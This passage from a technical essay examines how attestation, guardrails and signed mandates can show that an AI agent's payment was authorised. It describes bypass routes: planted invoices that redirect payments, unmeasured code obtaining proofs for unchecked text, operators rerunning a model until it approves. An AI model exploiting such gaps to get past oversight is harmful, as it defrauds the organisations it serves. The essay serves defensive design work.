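| Scheme | What the signature covers | Does the check detect the change? |
|---|---|---|
| WebAuthn login | Challenge, website's origin, authenticator data | No. The instruction comes later, with a cookie |
| App Attest assertion | App identifier, counter, digest of client data | Yes, if the client data include the sum |
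| Play Integrity token | Google's verdicts and the request hash | Yes, if the hashed data include the sum |
| OAuth proof of possession | Intended server, identifier, time, any challenge | No |
| OAuth with DPoP | Web address, method, identifier, time, any nonce | No |

Even if the signature covers the amount, the server could verify one copy of the instruction and execute another. For example, it might check the signed message but take the amount from a separate, unsigned field. It might also execute a valid instruction twice unless it tracks the counters or challenges it has already seen.

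### An agent at the controls of a genuine app

All three premises can be true even if no person has touched the device. For example, an agent might operate a company phone through Android's accessibility functions. It opens the genuine payment app, enters €480 and presses the pay button. The key has stayed on the device, only the payment app has used it, and the signed bytes match the instruction. The service can conclude that the app sent the request, but not that an employee did. The same is true when an agent controls a genuine browser after an employee has logged in.

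This case is easy to miss because "use" has two meanings in the premise about exclusive use. No other program can call the key directly, but any program that can press the app's buttons can make the app sign with it.

Play Integrity has an optional verdict that helps an app determine whether other running apps could capture the screen, draw over it or control the device (Android Developers Blog, 2025). The verdict automatically excludes apps that serve genuine accessibility purposes. According to Android Authority, a developer can respond by prompting the user to close the apps it detects.

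The verdict shows that an app was able to control the device, but not whether the app pressed the button. Such control can also be legitimate. The company in the example wants its agent to make payments, and a service that refused every automated device would block that agent along with the fraudsters.

### What a user's touch confirms

A payment service could require a human gesture, such as pressing a finger to a sensor. An agent that can click on anything in a browser cannot do that, but it may be able to satisfy a software authenticator on the same machine.

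W3C describes a login assertion as proof of the user's "presence and consent", but what the user consented to depends on what they saw. In W3C's sample login, the authenticator shows a menu of accounts and some information about the site making the request, but no payee or sum. An agent could prepare a €4,800 payment and trigger the prompt, and an employee might touch the sensor thinking they were logging in again.

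A user's gesture on the authenticator is good evidence of consent to a payment only if the user saw the payee and the sum and the signature covers those same details. If the authenticator signs only a random challenge, a web page could show €480 beside the prompt and submit €4,800, and the bank would receive a valid signature but no evidence of what the page displayed. If the bank instead derives the challenge from a digest of the whole transaction, the signature covers the €4,800, but the user might still have seen only a login prompt.

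Secure Payment Confirmation, a W3C specification built on WebAuthn, aims to meet both conditions. The browser, rather than the merchant's web page, displays the payee, the amount and the card or account to be charged. If the user approves, the browser adds these details to the client data, and the authenticator signs a digest of them along with the challenge. The bank verifies the signature and compares the signed details with the payment it is about to make. If a dishonest merchant advertises one price and requests another, the browser shows the user the requested price.

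The bank still has to trust the browser to display the same details that it submits for signing. An authenticator with its own screen could in principle show them independently, but many have no screen, and W3C notes that the computer or phone must then display the prompts. Malware that controls the browser, or draws "€480" over the real figure, could obtain a valid signature on €4,800. Even on an uncompromised machine, a signature cannot prove that the employee read the screen before touching the sensor.

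Confirmation of this kind also needs a person at the device for every payment, which the company gave its agent a mandate to avoid. At 17:00 the agent's program signs the €480 instruction by itself with an attested key. The signature covers the payee, the sum and a fresh challenge. If the three premises hold, the payment service can identify the client that signed the instruction and look up the company that registered the key, but the signature does not show whether the company allowed the payment. A signature would also verify if the program made it at 19:00, an hour after the mandate expired, or for a supplier that the company had never approved.

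## Tying one output to attested code

A signature from an attested key can identify the client that sent the €480 instruction, but it reveals little about the code that composed the instruction. A quote can link the two because its field for the caller's data (report data in Intel SGX, qualifying data in a TPM) can hold more than a nonce. If a measured program puts a digest of its output in that field, the hardware signs the digest together with the measurements, and an output substituted later won't match the digest. Sokolov's *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes this technique as a standard pattern and applies it to records of agents' actions.

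### What a checker learns

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out the general scheme. A public program *f* runs inside a TEE on an input *x* and, where needed, a secret input *s*. It produces a response *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*) and computes a commitment, which is a digest that fixes both texts:

d = Hash(x, r)

The program asks the TEE for a signed document containing *d* and *m*, the measurement of *f*. Someone who receives *x*, *r* and the document can check the signature and the measurement as in any quote, except that they can compute the expected measurement from the published source of *f*. They can also make a new check, that the digest of *x* and *r* equals *d*. If it does, these are the texts the program committed to.

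To conclude that *f* produced *r* from *x*, the checker also needs to know what *f* does. The hardware signs whatever value the field contains, so *d* alone does not prove where *r* came from. The conclusion holds because the published code computes *d* from the real input and response and provides no other way to fill the field. If a program instead computed *d* from any text its operator typed in, all three checks could pass on a response the operator had invented.

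Inside a TEE, the protected code requests its own quote, but a TPM serves the whole machine, so any software with access to the attestation key can request a quote and choose the qualifying data. With a TPM, the checker therefore also has to establish from the measurements that only the intended program could have made the request.

The commitment protects only the data included in it. Jin and colleagues allow a program to commit to the response alone, as Hash(*r*), and their chat demonstration does so. If a manager asks such a system whether to approve a €480 invoice and it replies "Yes, go ahead", the operator could present the same reply and signed document to a manager who had asked about a €4,800 invoice. Committing to the question as well as the reply would expose the swap. If two people might ask the same question, the input also needs a nonce to distinguish their requests.

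Bicakci's design for grant evaluation covers more, with a signed bundle that includes digests of the applicant's original file, the cleaned-up text, the model's full input and its output. An appeal board can use these to check whether the agency gave the model a shortened application. But the cleaning happens outside the TEE, so the board still has to confirm from a log that the cleaning followed the rules.

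Bicakci also avoids requesting a fresh quote for every output. The TEE generates a signing key at the start of a session, the attestation report certifies the key, and the key signs each bundle. This saves time, but the quote gets older the longer the key stays in use.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

A guardrail is a check that restricts an agent's tool calls or responses, either by fixed rules or by predicting whether they are safe. Jin and colleagues consider a developer who offers an agent as an online service and advertises that the agent has a guardrail. Users cannot inspect the service, so a careless or dishonest developer could leave the guardrail out.

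In Proof-of-Guardrail, the public program *f* is a wrapper that contains the guardrail and handles everything that enters or leaves the agent. The TEE first measures the wrapper, then loads the developer's private agent as the secret input *s*. The developer can keep the agent's prompts confidential, while users can still check the wrapper against its published source.

The researchers tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that plans, uses tools and answers messages on chat platforms. They ran it in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE. A proxy inside the enclave was OpenClaw's only route to a language model, and it applied the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs. The two guardrails tested were Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a tool that extracts factual claims from a response and checks them by web search.

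Verification caught every simulated case of tampering. The measurement failed to match in all 10 trials that changed a line of the guardrail's code. The signature check failed in all 100 trials that changed a random byte of the signed document, and the digest failed to match in all 100 that changed the response. These trials show that the implementation works, though sound digests and signatures made the results nearly certain. The trials did not include an attacker who leaves the code and the response unchanged and looks for harmful text that the guardrail will pass.

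Running inside the enclave slowed each step by 25 to 38%:

| Step | Ordinary server | In the enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Response in the safety test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Response in the factuality test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

Producing the signed document took about another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took about 5. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server that could run OpenClaw, which cost $0.0104. Jin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to memory, because the enclave has to hold the entire guardrail runtime, including a Linux kernel. The cost is still modest, at roughly $140 a month instead of $8.

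The guardrail's accuracy limits how useful the proof is. On a public set of test conversations, Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 0.54 for unsafe content, so it missed 46% of the unsafe texts. Each of those could have gone out with a valid proof. Its precision was 0.59, so about four in ten of its warnings were about safe text. Loki did better on its test, catching 81% of the false statements.

The experiments also sent every model call to services outside the enclave, including calls to GPT-5.1, which composed the responses, and Llama Guard 3, which judged them. The local measurement does not cover models that run elsewhere, so if the provider replaced Llama Guard with a weaker classifier, all three checks would still pass. Jin and colleagues point out that the wrapper can require a particular server certificate, which would prove that it reached the genuine service. They leave it to the checker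 to decide whether to trust that service.

Users need the guardrail's source code to compute the expected measurement, but publishing it also lets a dishonest developer practise attacks on the guardrail. For example, the developer of a financial news agent could learn to get misleading advice past the check and then offer proof that the check ran. The paper therefore warns against advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

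### The case for an attested gate

A recall of 0.54 is a weakness of Llama Guard, and attestation is not to blame for it. Suppose that the company replaces the classifier with a short program, a gate, that releases a payment instruction only if the payee and the sum satisfy a written policy. Platform attestation then has a much stronger claim to cover actions:

1. The measured gate releases an instruction only if it satisfies the policy.
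2. The quote and the commitment show that the measured gate released this instruction.
3. Therefore, this instruction satisfies the policy.

The argument is valid, and its conclusion holds even if the model is erratic or hostile. Nobody can publish the digest of an instruction before the agent has composed it, but the gate's code is fixed, so its publisher can supply a reference value in advance. The gate then evaluates each instruction as it arrives.

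KNOX is the system closest to this argument. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents it as a regulatory sandbox, where authorities can observe an AI system before it reaches the market. Before the agent starts work, KNOX turns the user's prompt into a manifest that lists the applicable regulations, the expected sequence of tool calls, the permitted requests to the operating system and any conditions for stopping. A monitor checks each proposed action against the manifest and blocks any that doesn't match. KNOX records the actions and verdicts in a graph, and attestation covers the manifest, the verdicts and the graph. The prototype ran on Intel TDX with an Nvidia H100 processor, and *KNOX* reports that attestation added less than 1% to the running time.

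The argument is sound only if four conditions hold, any of which can fail: every action passes through the gate, the gate applies the policy correctly, the policy and the facts it relies on are genuine, and unmeasured code cannot bypass the gate.

#### Whether every action passes through

*Agenra* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls against a policy, explicitly assumes that all relevant messages, file changes, delegations and protected responses go through a point that its model covers. If a company's agent had a second route, such as an old payment key in a configuration file, an instruction sent with that key would never reach the gate.

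The payment service can close such routes by refusing any instruction that lacks evidence from the gate. It could also run its own gate. *ACLE-MCP* (2026) does this for services that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Before the service executes a request, its gate checks the sender's proof of possession, an appraisal of the software that sent the request, and limits on the tool, the operation and its parameters. In tests, the full system blocked all six kinds of misuse tried, including calls to the wrong tool, reuse of old authority and extra steps inserted into a chain of calls. Versions with some checks removed blocked only some of the six.

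A gate at the point of effect has a practical advantage, because nobody can move the money without going through the payment service. The company may still want its own gate for actions that affect only its own systems.

#### Whether the gate is correct

A digest identifies the gate's code but doesn't show whether that code has bugs. Code that enforces a rule about a payee and a maximum sum is simple enough to test thoroughly or even prove correct. *Agenra* checks calls with a core whose functions have proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. According to the paper, the proofs don't cover the code that translates policies, the code that carries messages to and from the core, or Lean's own compiler, all of which also have to work properly.

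Other rules are hard to handle this way. To decide whether an action complies with data protection law, KNOX describes the action by its sender, recipient, subject, type of data and terms of transmission, then has a language model judge it. The evidence can show that the approved model allowed the action, but the model may have applied the law incorrectly. AP2 avoids this problem by letting only deterministic code approve purchases.

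#### Whether the policy and inputs are genuine

The evidence has to cover the gate's policy, including the €500 limit, as well as its code, in either the measurement or the commitment. The policy may also be incomplete, and *Agenra* acknowledges that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement that its policy omits.

The facts the gate uses need the same care. To enforce a total of €500, it has to keep a record of earlier payments. If someone restarts it with an old copy of that record, it may approve a further €480. To enforce the 18:00 deadline, it needs a trustworthy clock.

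Some of the inputs come from the agent itself. *AgentCap* (2026), another system for authorising tool calls, requires each request to state the agent's intent. It does not treat that statement as evidence of good behaviour, since the model wrote it, but it can check where the arguments came from. The policy's author labels sources as trusted, such as the user's instruction, or untrusted, such as documents the agent has retrieved. The gate can then allow a payment that the user requested but reject a payee whose details appeared only in a document. This would stop the planted invoice that redirects €480 to a fraudster, if the policy's author has labelled the sources correctly.

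KNOX derives its manifest from the user's prompt, so a mistake in planning becomes a mistake in the policy. Its threat model assumes the adversary can only plant text in the outside material that the agent reads while carrying out the plan. A payment service that received the manifest would still need evidence that the company had written the prompt.

#### Whether unmeasured code can get around it

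Proof-of-Guardrail loads the developer's agent after the TEE has measured the wrapper. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a vulnerability in the wrapper could let this unmeasured agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. They suggest limiting what the developer supplies to prompts and other non-executable material.

In the chat demonstration, when the agent decides to offer proof, it sends its intended response to a small server inside the enclave, which obtains the signed document. The response has already passed the guardrail, because the model wrote it through the proxy. If unmeasured code could contact the server directly, it could obtain a valid document for text the guardrail never examined.

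For the supplier payment, careful engineering could meet all four conditions. The gate would need only a few rules, protected records of past payments and sole control of the credential that the payment service accepts. The quote would then be strong evidence that the €480 instruction complied with the gate's policy. Proof-of-Guardrail as tested falls well short of this, mainly because its gate depends on an outside model that often errs.

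### Earlier attempts to attest behaviour

Researchers have tried for more than twenty years to extend attestation from programs to what programs do. In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) objected that a remote party wants assurance about a program's behaviour but receives only the identity of its executable, and has to trust the vendor for the rest. They also noted that users install software patches in different combinations, so the list of acceptable digests grows exponentially.

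Their alternative was to attest a virtual machine, a program that runs other programs written in portable code, as Java's does. The virtual machine would then check or enforce properties of the programs it ran. It could confirm that a program used a restricted interface with no arbitrary network connections, monitor the program's inputs as it ran, or apply analysis code sent by the remote party. An attested gate similarly uses a fixed, measured layer to provide assurance about something more changeable. Checking was easier for the virtual machine, however, because portable code contains types and other structure that an analyst can check, while a language model's weights contain nothing comparable.

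In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, Sadeghi and Stüble proposed that a platform prove it has a property, such as strict separation between processes, without revealing its configuration. They were partly concerned about competition, because a content provider that approved only a few mainstream configurations might shut out Linux users. A trusted third party could instead evaluate a configuration and certify that it provides the property. The checker would no longer need to recognise every version, but would depend on the evaluator. Sadeghi and Stüble conceded that determining a configuration's properties automatically was difficult, if not impossible, and that even the companies demanding such properties could not specify them formally.

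*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) brought property attestation to large generative models. It covers properties of training and inference, and extends protection from the main processor to the graphics processor, which does most of the computation. It added less than 11% to the time for common operations. Such a framework can address the problem of an unmeasured outside model, but only for properties that somebody has defined.

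#### Following the path of execution

A program can misbehave even when its code is intact. An attacker who exploits a memory error can make the program run fragments of its own code in a harmful order. This adds no code, so the digest stays the same.

Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, addressed this with control-flow attestation. They divided a program into blocks of instructions and had a protected component update a digest whenever execution left a block:

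Hᵢ = H(Hᵢ₋₁, Nᵢ)

Here Nᵢ identifies the block, and the chain starts from zero. The calculation resembles the one in a TPM's registers, but it records the steps a program takes instead of the components loaded. The verifier computes a list of the final values for all legitimate paths in advance, so a hijacked program produces a value that is not on the list. Loops would make this list very long, since each number of repetitions produces a different value. C-FLAT therefore measures each loop separately, as if it were a small program.

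The researchers tested it on syringe pump software with about 13,000 instructions. They acknowledged that finding all the paths through a general program is an open problem. They also excluded attacks that corrupt data without changing the program's path.

*OAT* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2018) covers some of those attacks. In its example, an attacker tampers with a robotic arm's sensor and uses it to overwrite part of a command. The arm runs its normal movement code but goes to the wrong position. OAT attests one operation at a time. It requires that execution follow a legitimate path and that each critical variable have the same value when the program uses it as when the program last set it. The verifier follows a compact record of the path instead of comparing one digest with a list. In tests on five real programs, OAT slowed execution by 2.7% on average.

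According to *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026), early methods sent a single digest, while current auditing systems send a log of the program's path and pause the program until the verifier confirms that it accepts the evidence.

#### Proving that code ran

Ordinary attestation of a small device shows that certain code is in its memory. It does not show that the code ran, finished or produced a particular output, as De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues explain in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019). Malware could also alter the code, run it and restore the original before the device attests.

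Their design, later named APEX, provides a proof of execution. The device runs the code first and attests afterwards. Special hardware keeps a flag that equals 1 only if the code ran to completion without interference and its output has not changed. *Tiny-CFA* (2020) describes how the attestation then covers the flag, the code and the output together. A smart meter with this protection could prove that a reading came from the approved measuring routine, even if an attacker controlled all the meter's other software.

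The commitment in Proof-of-Guardrail does a similar job to APEX for a much larger program, and it shares a limitation with APEX. *Tiny-CFA* notes that APEX assumes the approved code has no bugs and, by default, doesn't defend against attacks that hijack that code while it runs. Besides proof that the code ran, other evidence is therefore needed to show that running it was enough.

#### Why an agent is harder to specify

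All these methods compare behaviour with a specification, and an open-ended agent rarely has one. Suppose the agent opens a genuine invoice one day and instructs the service to pay the supplier, then opens a planted invoice another day and instructs it to pay a fraudster. In both cases the harness sends text to the model, reads the reply and calls the payment tool, so C-FLAT could record the same path. OAT's test for critical variables could also pass for the fraudulent payment, because the harness assigned the fraudster's account number to the payee variable in the normal way and nothing corrupted it afterwards.

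Duddu and colleagues draw the same distinction. Prompt injection resembles control-flow hijacking, since the agent does something outside its intended path, but it need not corrupt the program's memory. They point to data-flow integrity, which restricts the sources that may influence a sensitive value, as a complement. This is closer to what an agent needs, but an agent that pays invoices has to read them. A rule that the payee must come from the user's instruction would stop the fraud, but the same rule could not apply to the amount if only the invoice states what the company owes.

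KNOX makes the problem manageable by writing a separate specification for each prompt. This works well when a planner can foresee the steps, as in "fetch the product reviews, summarise them and email the summary". A request to sort out the month's overdue bills is harder to specify, because the right next step depends on what the agent finds. Broadening the specification to avoid blocking legitimate work would let more mistakes through.

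*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists attestation of agents' actions at run time as an open gap. It attributes the difficulty to language models' random variation, heavy memory use and piece-by-piece output. The memory problem looks solvable, since PAL*M and KNOX both run on current hardware, but random variation is a separate issue.

### What sampling does to the claim

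A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs on the same input can differ.

Sokolov observes that the link between an outcome and the platform's attested state holds whether the software sampled at random or always took the most likely token. But an auditor cannot rerun the model on the recorded input and expect the recorded output, so a mismatch does not prove tampering. The evidence ties this output to this attested state without showing that the model could have given no other output.

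The stronger check is still possible in principle, but the attested state would have to include the sampling settings and the internal state of the random number generator when the response began. Recording the generator's seed instead of its internal state is enough only if the software resets the generator and uses a fixed algorithm.

The auditor would also need to reproduce the arithmetic exactly. Computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1, while 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) gives 0. Processors that divide a long sum among many parallel units may add the parts in a different order on each run. The differences are usually tiny, but one can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is chosen, and that can change the rest of the output.

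A mathematical proof of the computation would make re-running it unnecessary. Bicakci describes zero-knowledge proofs, which let a checker confirm that a model ran correctly without seeing its weights or trusting the chip's manufacturer. But producing such proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters still takes too much computation to be practical.

Sampling also lets a dishonest operator choose among outputs. Suppose a model asked to review a doubtful invoice approves it one time in twenty. An operator who runs the attested program twenty times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one approval, and can present that response with its genuine quote and discard the others. To reveal the discarded runs, the program would have to number its attempts and keep the count across restarts.

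A deterministic gate limits the damage because it applies the same rules to every sampled instruction. If the policy allows only the named supplier and a total of €500, the gate will reject an instruction for €4,800 however many times the operator tries. A guardrail that is a language model offers less protection, since an operator who keeps trying may eventually find a wording that it passes.

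## Showing that an action was authorised

An attested gate can show that the €480 instruction satisfied a written policy. The payment service still has to establish that the policy came from someone authorised to spend the company's money, and that the permission was in force at 17:00.

Banks already check entitlements, spending limits and second approvals, but *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) points out that they do this inside their own systems, where a counterparty cannot verify the outcome. The problem is older than AI agents. A finance director may rely on a delegation that the company has since reduced, or a supplier's bank details may change after an invoice is approved but before it is paid. When an agent makes the payment, no employee is there to notice an unfamiliar account number.

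### Conditions at the point of effect

An act is authorised if six conditions hold together when the request reaches the point of effect:

1. A principal entitled to grant the authority issued the mandate.
2. The mandate grants it to this agent.
3. The mandate covers this action with these parameters.
4. The mandate has not expired.
5. Nobody with the right to revoke the mandate has done so.
6. Enough of the allowance is left, whether the mandate limits money or the number of uses.

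If one condition fails, the act is unauthorised, however good the evidence for the other five. Each condition needs its own evidence:

| Condition | What the payment service needs |
|---|---|
| Entitled issuer | The issuer's signature, and a record of who may grant such authority for the company |
| This agent | The agent's public key in the mandate, and that key's signature on the request |
| This action | The mandate's limits, and the exact payee, sum and currency requested |
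| Unexpired | The expiry time and a reliable clock |
| Unrevoked | A recent answer from whoever records revocations |
| Unspent | A running total of what the agent has spent or reserved |

Signed documents can settle most of the first four rows but not the last two, because a mandate signed at 09:00 contains no information about what the company or the agent did afterwards. Blackburn and colleagues therefore separate the grant from its current validity. Their design keeps the grant as a permanent record, adds a new entry whenever someone amends or revokes it, and checks at each request whether the authority is still valid.

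The issuer's right to delegate is easy to overlook. Suppose an accounts assistant signs the €500 mandate with a genuine company key, but the company lets only its finance director delegate payments. Every signature will verify, but the payment will still be unauthorised. Even the director's limit for delegating payments may be lower than their limit for approving them. In an example from Blackburn and colleagues, a finance director called Jane can approve vendor payments of up to $100,000, but needs a second approver above $25,000. Her company lets her delegate only $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month to an agent, and only for approved cloud-services vendors.

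An agent's access to a tool does not show that the agent had permission to use it. In their survey of the field, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) add that permission for one step does not extend to the next. An agent allowed to read a supplier's contract may not be allowed to send it to an outside service for a summary.

### Reasoning along a chain of authority

The company's agent signed the €480 instruction, so the payment service needs a reason to treat the agent's signature as the company's decision. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi, Burrows and Wobber, 1992) gives a way to reason about this, based on a relation called "speaks for". If A speaks for B, anyone may treat a statement from A as though B had made it. A and B can be people, companies, machines or cryptographic keys.

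The reasoning for the payment goes as follows:

1. The service registered key K when the company opened its account, so K speaks for the company.
2. K signed a mandate under which the agent's key speaks for the company about payments to one supplier, up to €500 in total, before 18:00.
3. At 17:00 the agent's key signed an instruction to pay that supplier €480.
4. If the mandate is still in force and has enough left, the service may treat the instruction as the company's own.

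The limits in step 2 are essential because the plain relation has none. An agent that spoke for the company without limits could order a payment of €50,000 or close the account. The theory also allows for compound parties, such as an agent acting on behalf of a company. A service can then give the pair fewer rights than the company has by itself and distinguish the agent's requests from the staff's.

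Step 1 comes from the service's own records, and no signature proves it. Every chain starts with something the checker accepts on other grounds. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two possible starting points for purchases. In one, the user holds a credential from an issuer the checker trusts, such as a payment card credential. The issuer vouches for the screen on which the user approves a mandate, and the same credential can authorise many different agents. In the other, the checker trusts the agent's provider to obtain the user's consent and sign the mandate. This is simpler, but the checker has to establish trust with every provider. Each provider must also keep its signing key out of the agent's reach, because an agent that could use the key could write its own mandates.

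### What four kinds of credential bind

#### A bearer token with a broad scope

Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it. OAuth tokens often work this way, and their permissions are short labels called scopes. If the company's agent has a token with the scope "payments", the token shows the service that an authorisation server permitted payments of some kind. It does not identify the supplier or limit the sum to €500, so an agent misled by a planted invoice can use it to pay the fraudster. Requiring proof of possession of a key held on the device would stop a thief from using a copied token, but the scope would be just as broad.

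#### A delegation token

A delegation token identifies both the user and the agent. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an individual proposal without IETF endorsement, uses the field `sub` for the user and `act` for the agent. A service can then allow Alice to make a trade herself but refuse the same trade from her agent. It can also block one agent without blocking Alice. However, the token lets the agent do anything within its scope, and the two names do not show which trade Alice wanted.

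#### A transaction-specific token

Raut's proposal builds on transaction tokens, short-lived signed tokens that services pass to each other while handling a single request. They work inside a trust domain, a group of systems under a common security policy. In Raut's example, an agent asks a brokerage to buy 100 Microsoft shares for Alice. The brokerage's token service issues a token that names Alice and the agent, gives the order's details and expires after five minutes. If a later service receives this token with an order for 1,000 shares, it can detect the mismatch.

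The details come from the agent's call, so they show what the agent asked for when it reached the brokerage, but not whether Alice asked for 100 shares. The token also may not name a human principal. When an agent starts a task by itself, such as on a schedule, `sub` typically identifies the agent and `act` is absent. The company's payment agent could easily work this way, and the payment service would then have to find the mandate elsewhere.

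Other drafts put more of the mandate into the credential. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) proposed fields for the task, its constraints and the chain of delegation, but the draft expired in August 2026. A September Internet-Draft on the IETF site (IETF, 2026) describes an "Agent Authorization Envelope" with three mandatory parts: what the agent is to do, what limits apply and how long the authority lasts.

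#### A signed payment mandate

AP2 goes further, because the user directly approves the limits in advance. These limits and the agent's public key are contained in what the specification calls an "open" mandate. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for the specific purchase and presents both mandates.

In an example from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the open mandate allows up to $200 at one merchant and is valid for one hour. Thirteen seconds after the open mandate is created, the agent signs a closed mandate for $199. The closed mandate names the merchant and the card and contains a digest of the merchant's signed checkout. The checker verifies the chain of signatures, confirms that the agent has not changed any value the user fixed, and tests the purchase against each constraint.

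If the checker does not recognise a constraint, AP2 requires it to treat that constraint as failed. For limits on authority, this is safer than ignoring unfamiliar fields, as Raut's draft requires for an organisation's own additions to its tokens. If a user added the constraint "weekdays only", a checker that ignored it as unfamiliar would let the agent buy on a Sunday.

Both sides also have to read the numbers the same way. AP2 defines the maximum of an amount range as a whole number of cents, yet one of its examples sets the maximum at 100.50. A developer who copies the example might mean $100.50, but a checker that follows the definition could reject the value or read it as about one dollar.

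A dishonest agent might try to avoid these checks by leaving the mandate out. UCP, a commerce protocol that works with AP2, prevents this by requiring the merchant to refuse to complete a checkout without a mandate once the merchant and the agent's platform have agreed to use AP2 mandates. AP2 is still changing. FARIGATE, a vendor that checks AP2 mandates, notes that the protocol has moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, and that version 0.3 will need to be reviewed again.

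| Credential | Identifies the agent and its principal? | Fixes the payee and sum? | Who can use a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer token, broad scope | Not necessarily | No | Anyone |
| Delegation token | Yes | No | Anyone, unless it requires a key |
| Transaction token | Yes, if a user started the task | Yes, if the token service includes them | Services in the trust domain, for a few minutes |
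| AP2 open and closed mandates | Yes, through the chain of signatures | Yes | A new purchase needs the agent's key |

None of these credentials contains a reliable running total. An AP2 mandate can set a budget, but the checker has to keep count.

### Narrower authority for sub-agents

An agent may hand part of its work to another agent. The general rule is attenuation, which Otsuka and colleagues define as the requirement that each step in a delegation narrow the permitted actions and never widen them. If Mᵢ is the set of acts that the i-th mandate in a chain permits, the last agent's authority is whatever all of them permit:

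authority = M₁ ∩ M₂ ∩ … ∩ Mₙ

Suppose that the company's agent asks a sub-agent to settle one invoice and signs it a mandate for €200 to the same supplier, valid until 17:30. A payment service that receives a request from the sub-agent can check the chain in four steps:

1. Verify the company's signature on the first mandate and confirm that it allows the agent to delegate.
2. Verify that the key named in the first mandate signed the second, and that the key named in the second signed the request.
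3. Compare the two mandates limit by limit. The second may not add a payee, raise the maximum or extend the deadline.
4. Test the request against both mandates.

If the agent had written €800 by mistake, the intersection would still cap the sub-agent at €500. A strict checker would reject the chain anyway, since a mandate wider than its parent suggests an error or an attack.

Step 3 is easy for sums, dates and lists of payees, but hard for vague descriptions. No simple program can determine whether "urgent office purchases" is narrower than "routine supplier payments". Zhou and Zhang describe systems that choose a sub-agent's permissions by how closely their meaning matches the task, sometimes using a model. Cryptography can stop later agents from widening those permissions, but it cannot correct permissions that were too broad when they were chosen.

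Some tokens make widening impossible without a comparison by the recipient. Zhou and Zhang mention one system for groups of agents that uses macaroons, a format in which each holder can add restrictions. A macaroon ends with an authentication code, computed with a secret key. To add a restriction, the holder uses the old code as the key for a new one:

new code = MAC(old code, restriction)

The holder passes on the restrictions and the new code, but not the old one. The next agent can add another restriction in the same way, but it cannot remove one, because it cannot compute the old code from the new one. The issuer, which knows the original secret, recomputes the codes in order and compares the last one with the code it received. Other parties cannot do this without the secret, so they have to ask the issuer.

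Raut's proposal relies on a central token service instead. Before an agent calls another service, it should exchange its token there for a new one. The new token keeps the same user, original agent and transaction identifier, its scope can only shrink, and a counter records how many agents have taken part. Services further along see the current scope but not the earlier ones, so they have to trust that the token service narrowed it properly.

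The replacement can also record the lowest assurance level of any agent in the chain. If an unverified outside agent asks a well-protected internal agent to issue a refund, the request keeps the outside agent's low level. Without this rule, the outside agent could gain the internal agent's higher level by sending requests through that agent.

These methods work best within a single organisation. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but does not support longer chains, and that no deployed standard lets a checker verify such chains. Delegation between agents is out of scope for version 0.2 of AP2.

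### Revocation and old answers

If the company revokes its agent's mandate at 16:55, the payment service should refuse the €480 instruction at 17:00. The signature on the mandate will still verify, so the service has to check with the company or a status service whether the mandate is still in force. It can check at every request, or keep a recent signed answer and accept some risk that the answer is out of date.

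Blackburn and colleagues limit that risk with a test of the answer's age:

current time − time of the answer ≤ min(limit for this level of risk, limit in the policy)

For example, suppose the service holds an answer from 16:52. If its own rule for ordinary payments accepts answers up to 15 minutes old and the company's policy accepts them only up to 5, the 5-minute limit applies. At 17:00 the answer is 8 minutes old, so the service must ask again and will learn of the revocation. If both limits were 15 minutes, the payment would go through. For high-risk payments, such as those to a new payee, Blackburn and colleagues require a live answer every time.

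Revocation also has to reach sub-agents. Zhou and Zhang warn that a delegated agent can continue after its parent has changed plans, and that a queued action can outlast its approval. If the company revokes the agent's mandate, a service that checks only the sub-agent's own mandate will keep paying. The service needs to check every link in the delegation chain back to the company.

Disabling the sub-agent would also cut off any other department that uses it. VERA, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, treats delegations as links in a network. Revoking a delegation removes its link, and an agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of authority remains.

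### Two requests for €300

Suppose the agent has spent nothing and sends two instructions at the same moment, each to pay the named supplier €300. Each payment is within the €500 limit, but together they come to €600.

A payment service with several servers may process both €300 instructions at once. One server reads a total of €0, finds that a €300 payment is within the €500 limit, and pays. The other server reads the total before the first has updated it, makes the same calculation, and pays too. Both instructions have valid signatures, and both servers have followed the rule.

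AP2's budget constraint could allow this error. The checker adds the requested amount to the earlier payments, compares the sum with the maximum, and updates the total after approval. The definition does not mention simultaneous requests, so a developer who implements it as written could leave a gap between the comparison and the update.

The remedy is to reserve the money before paying, and to make the check and the reservation a single operation that no other request can interrupt:

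if spent + reserved + amount ≤ 500, then add the amount to reserved; otherwise refuse

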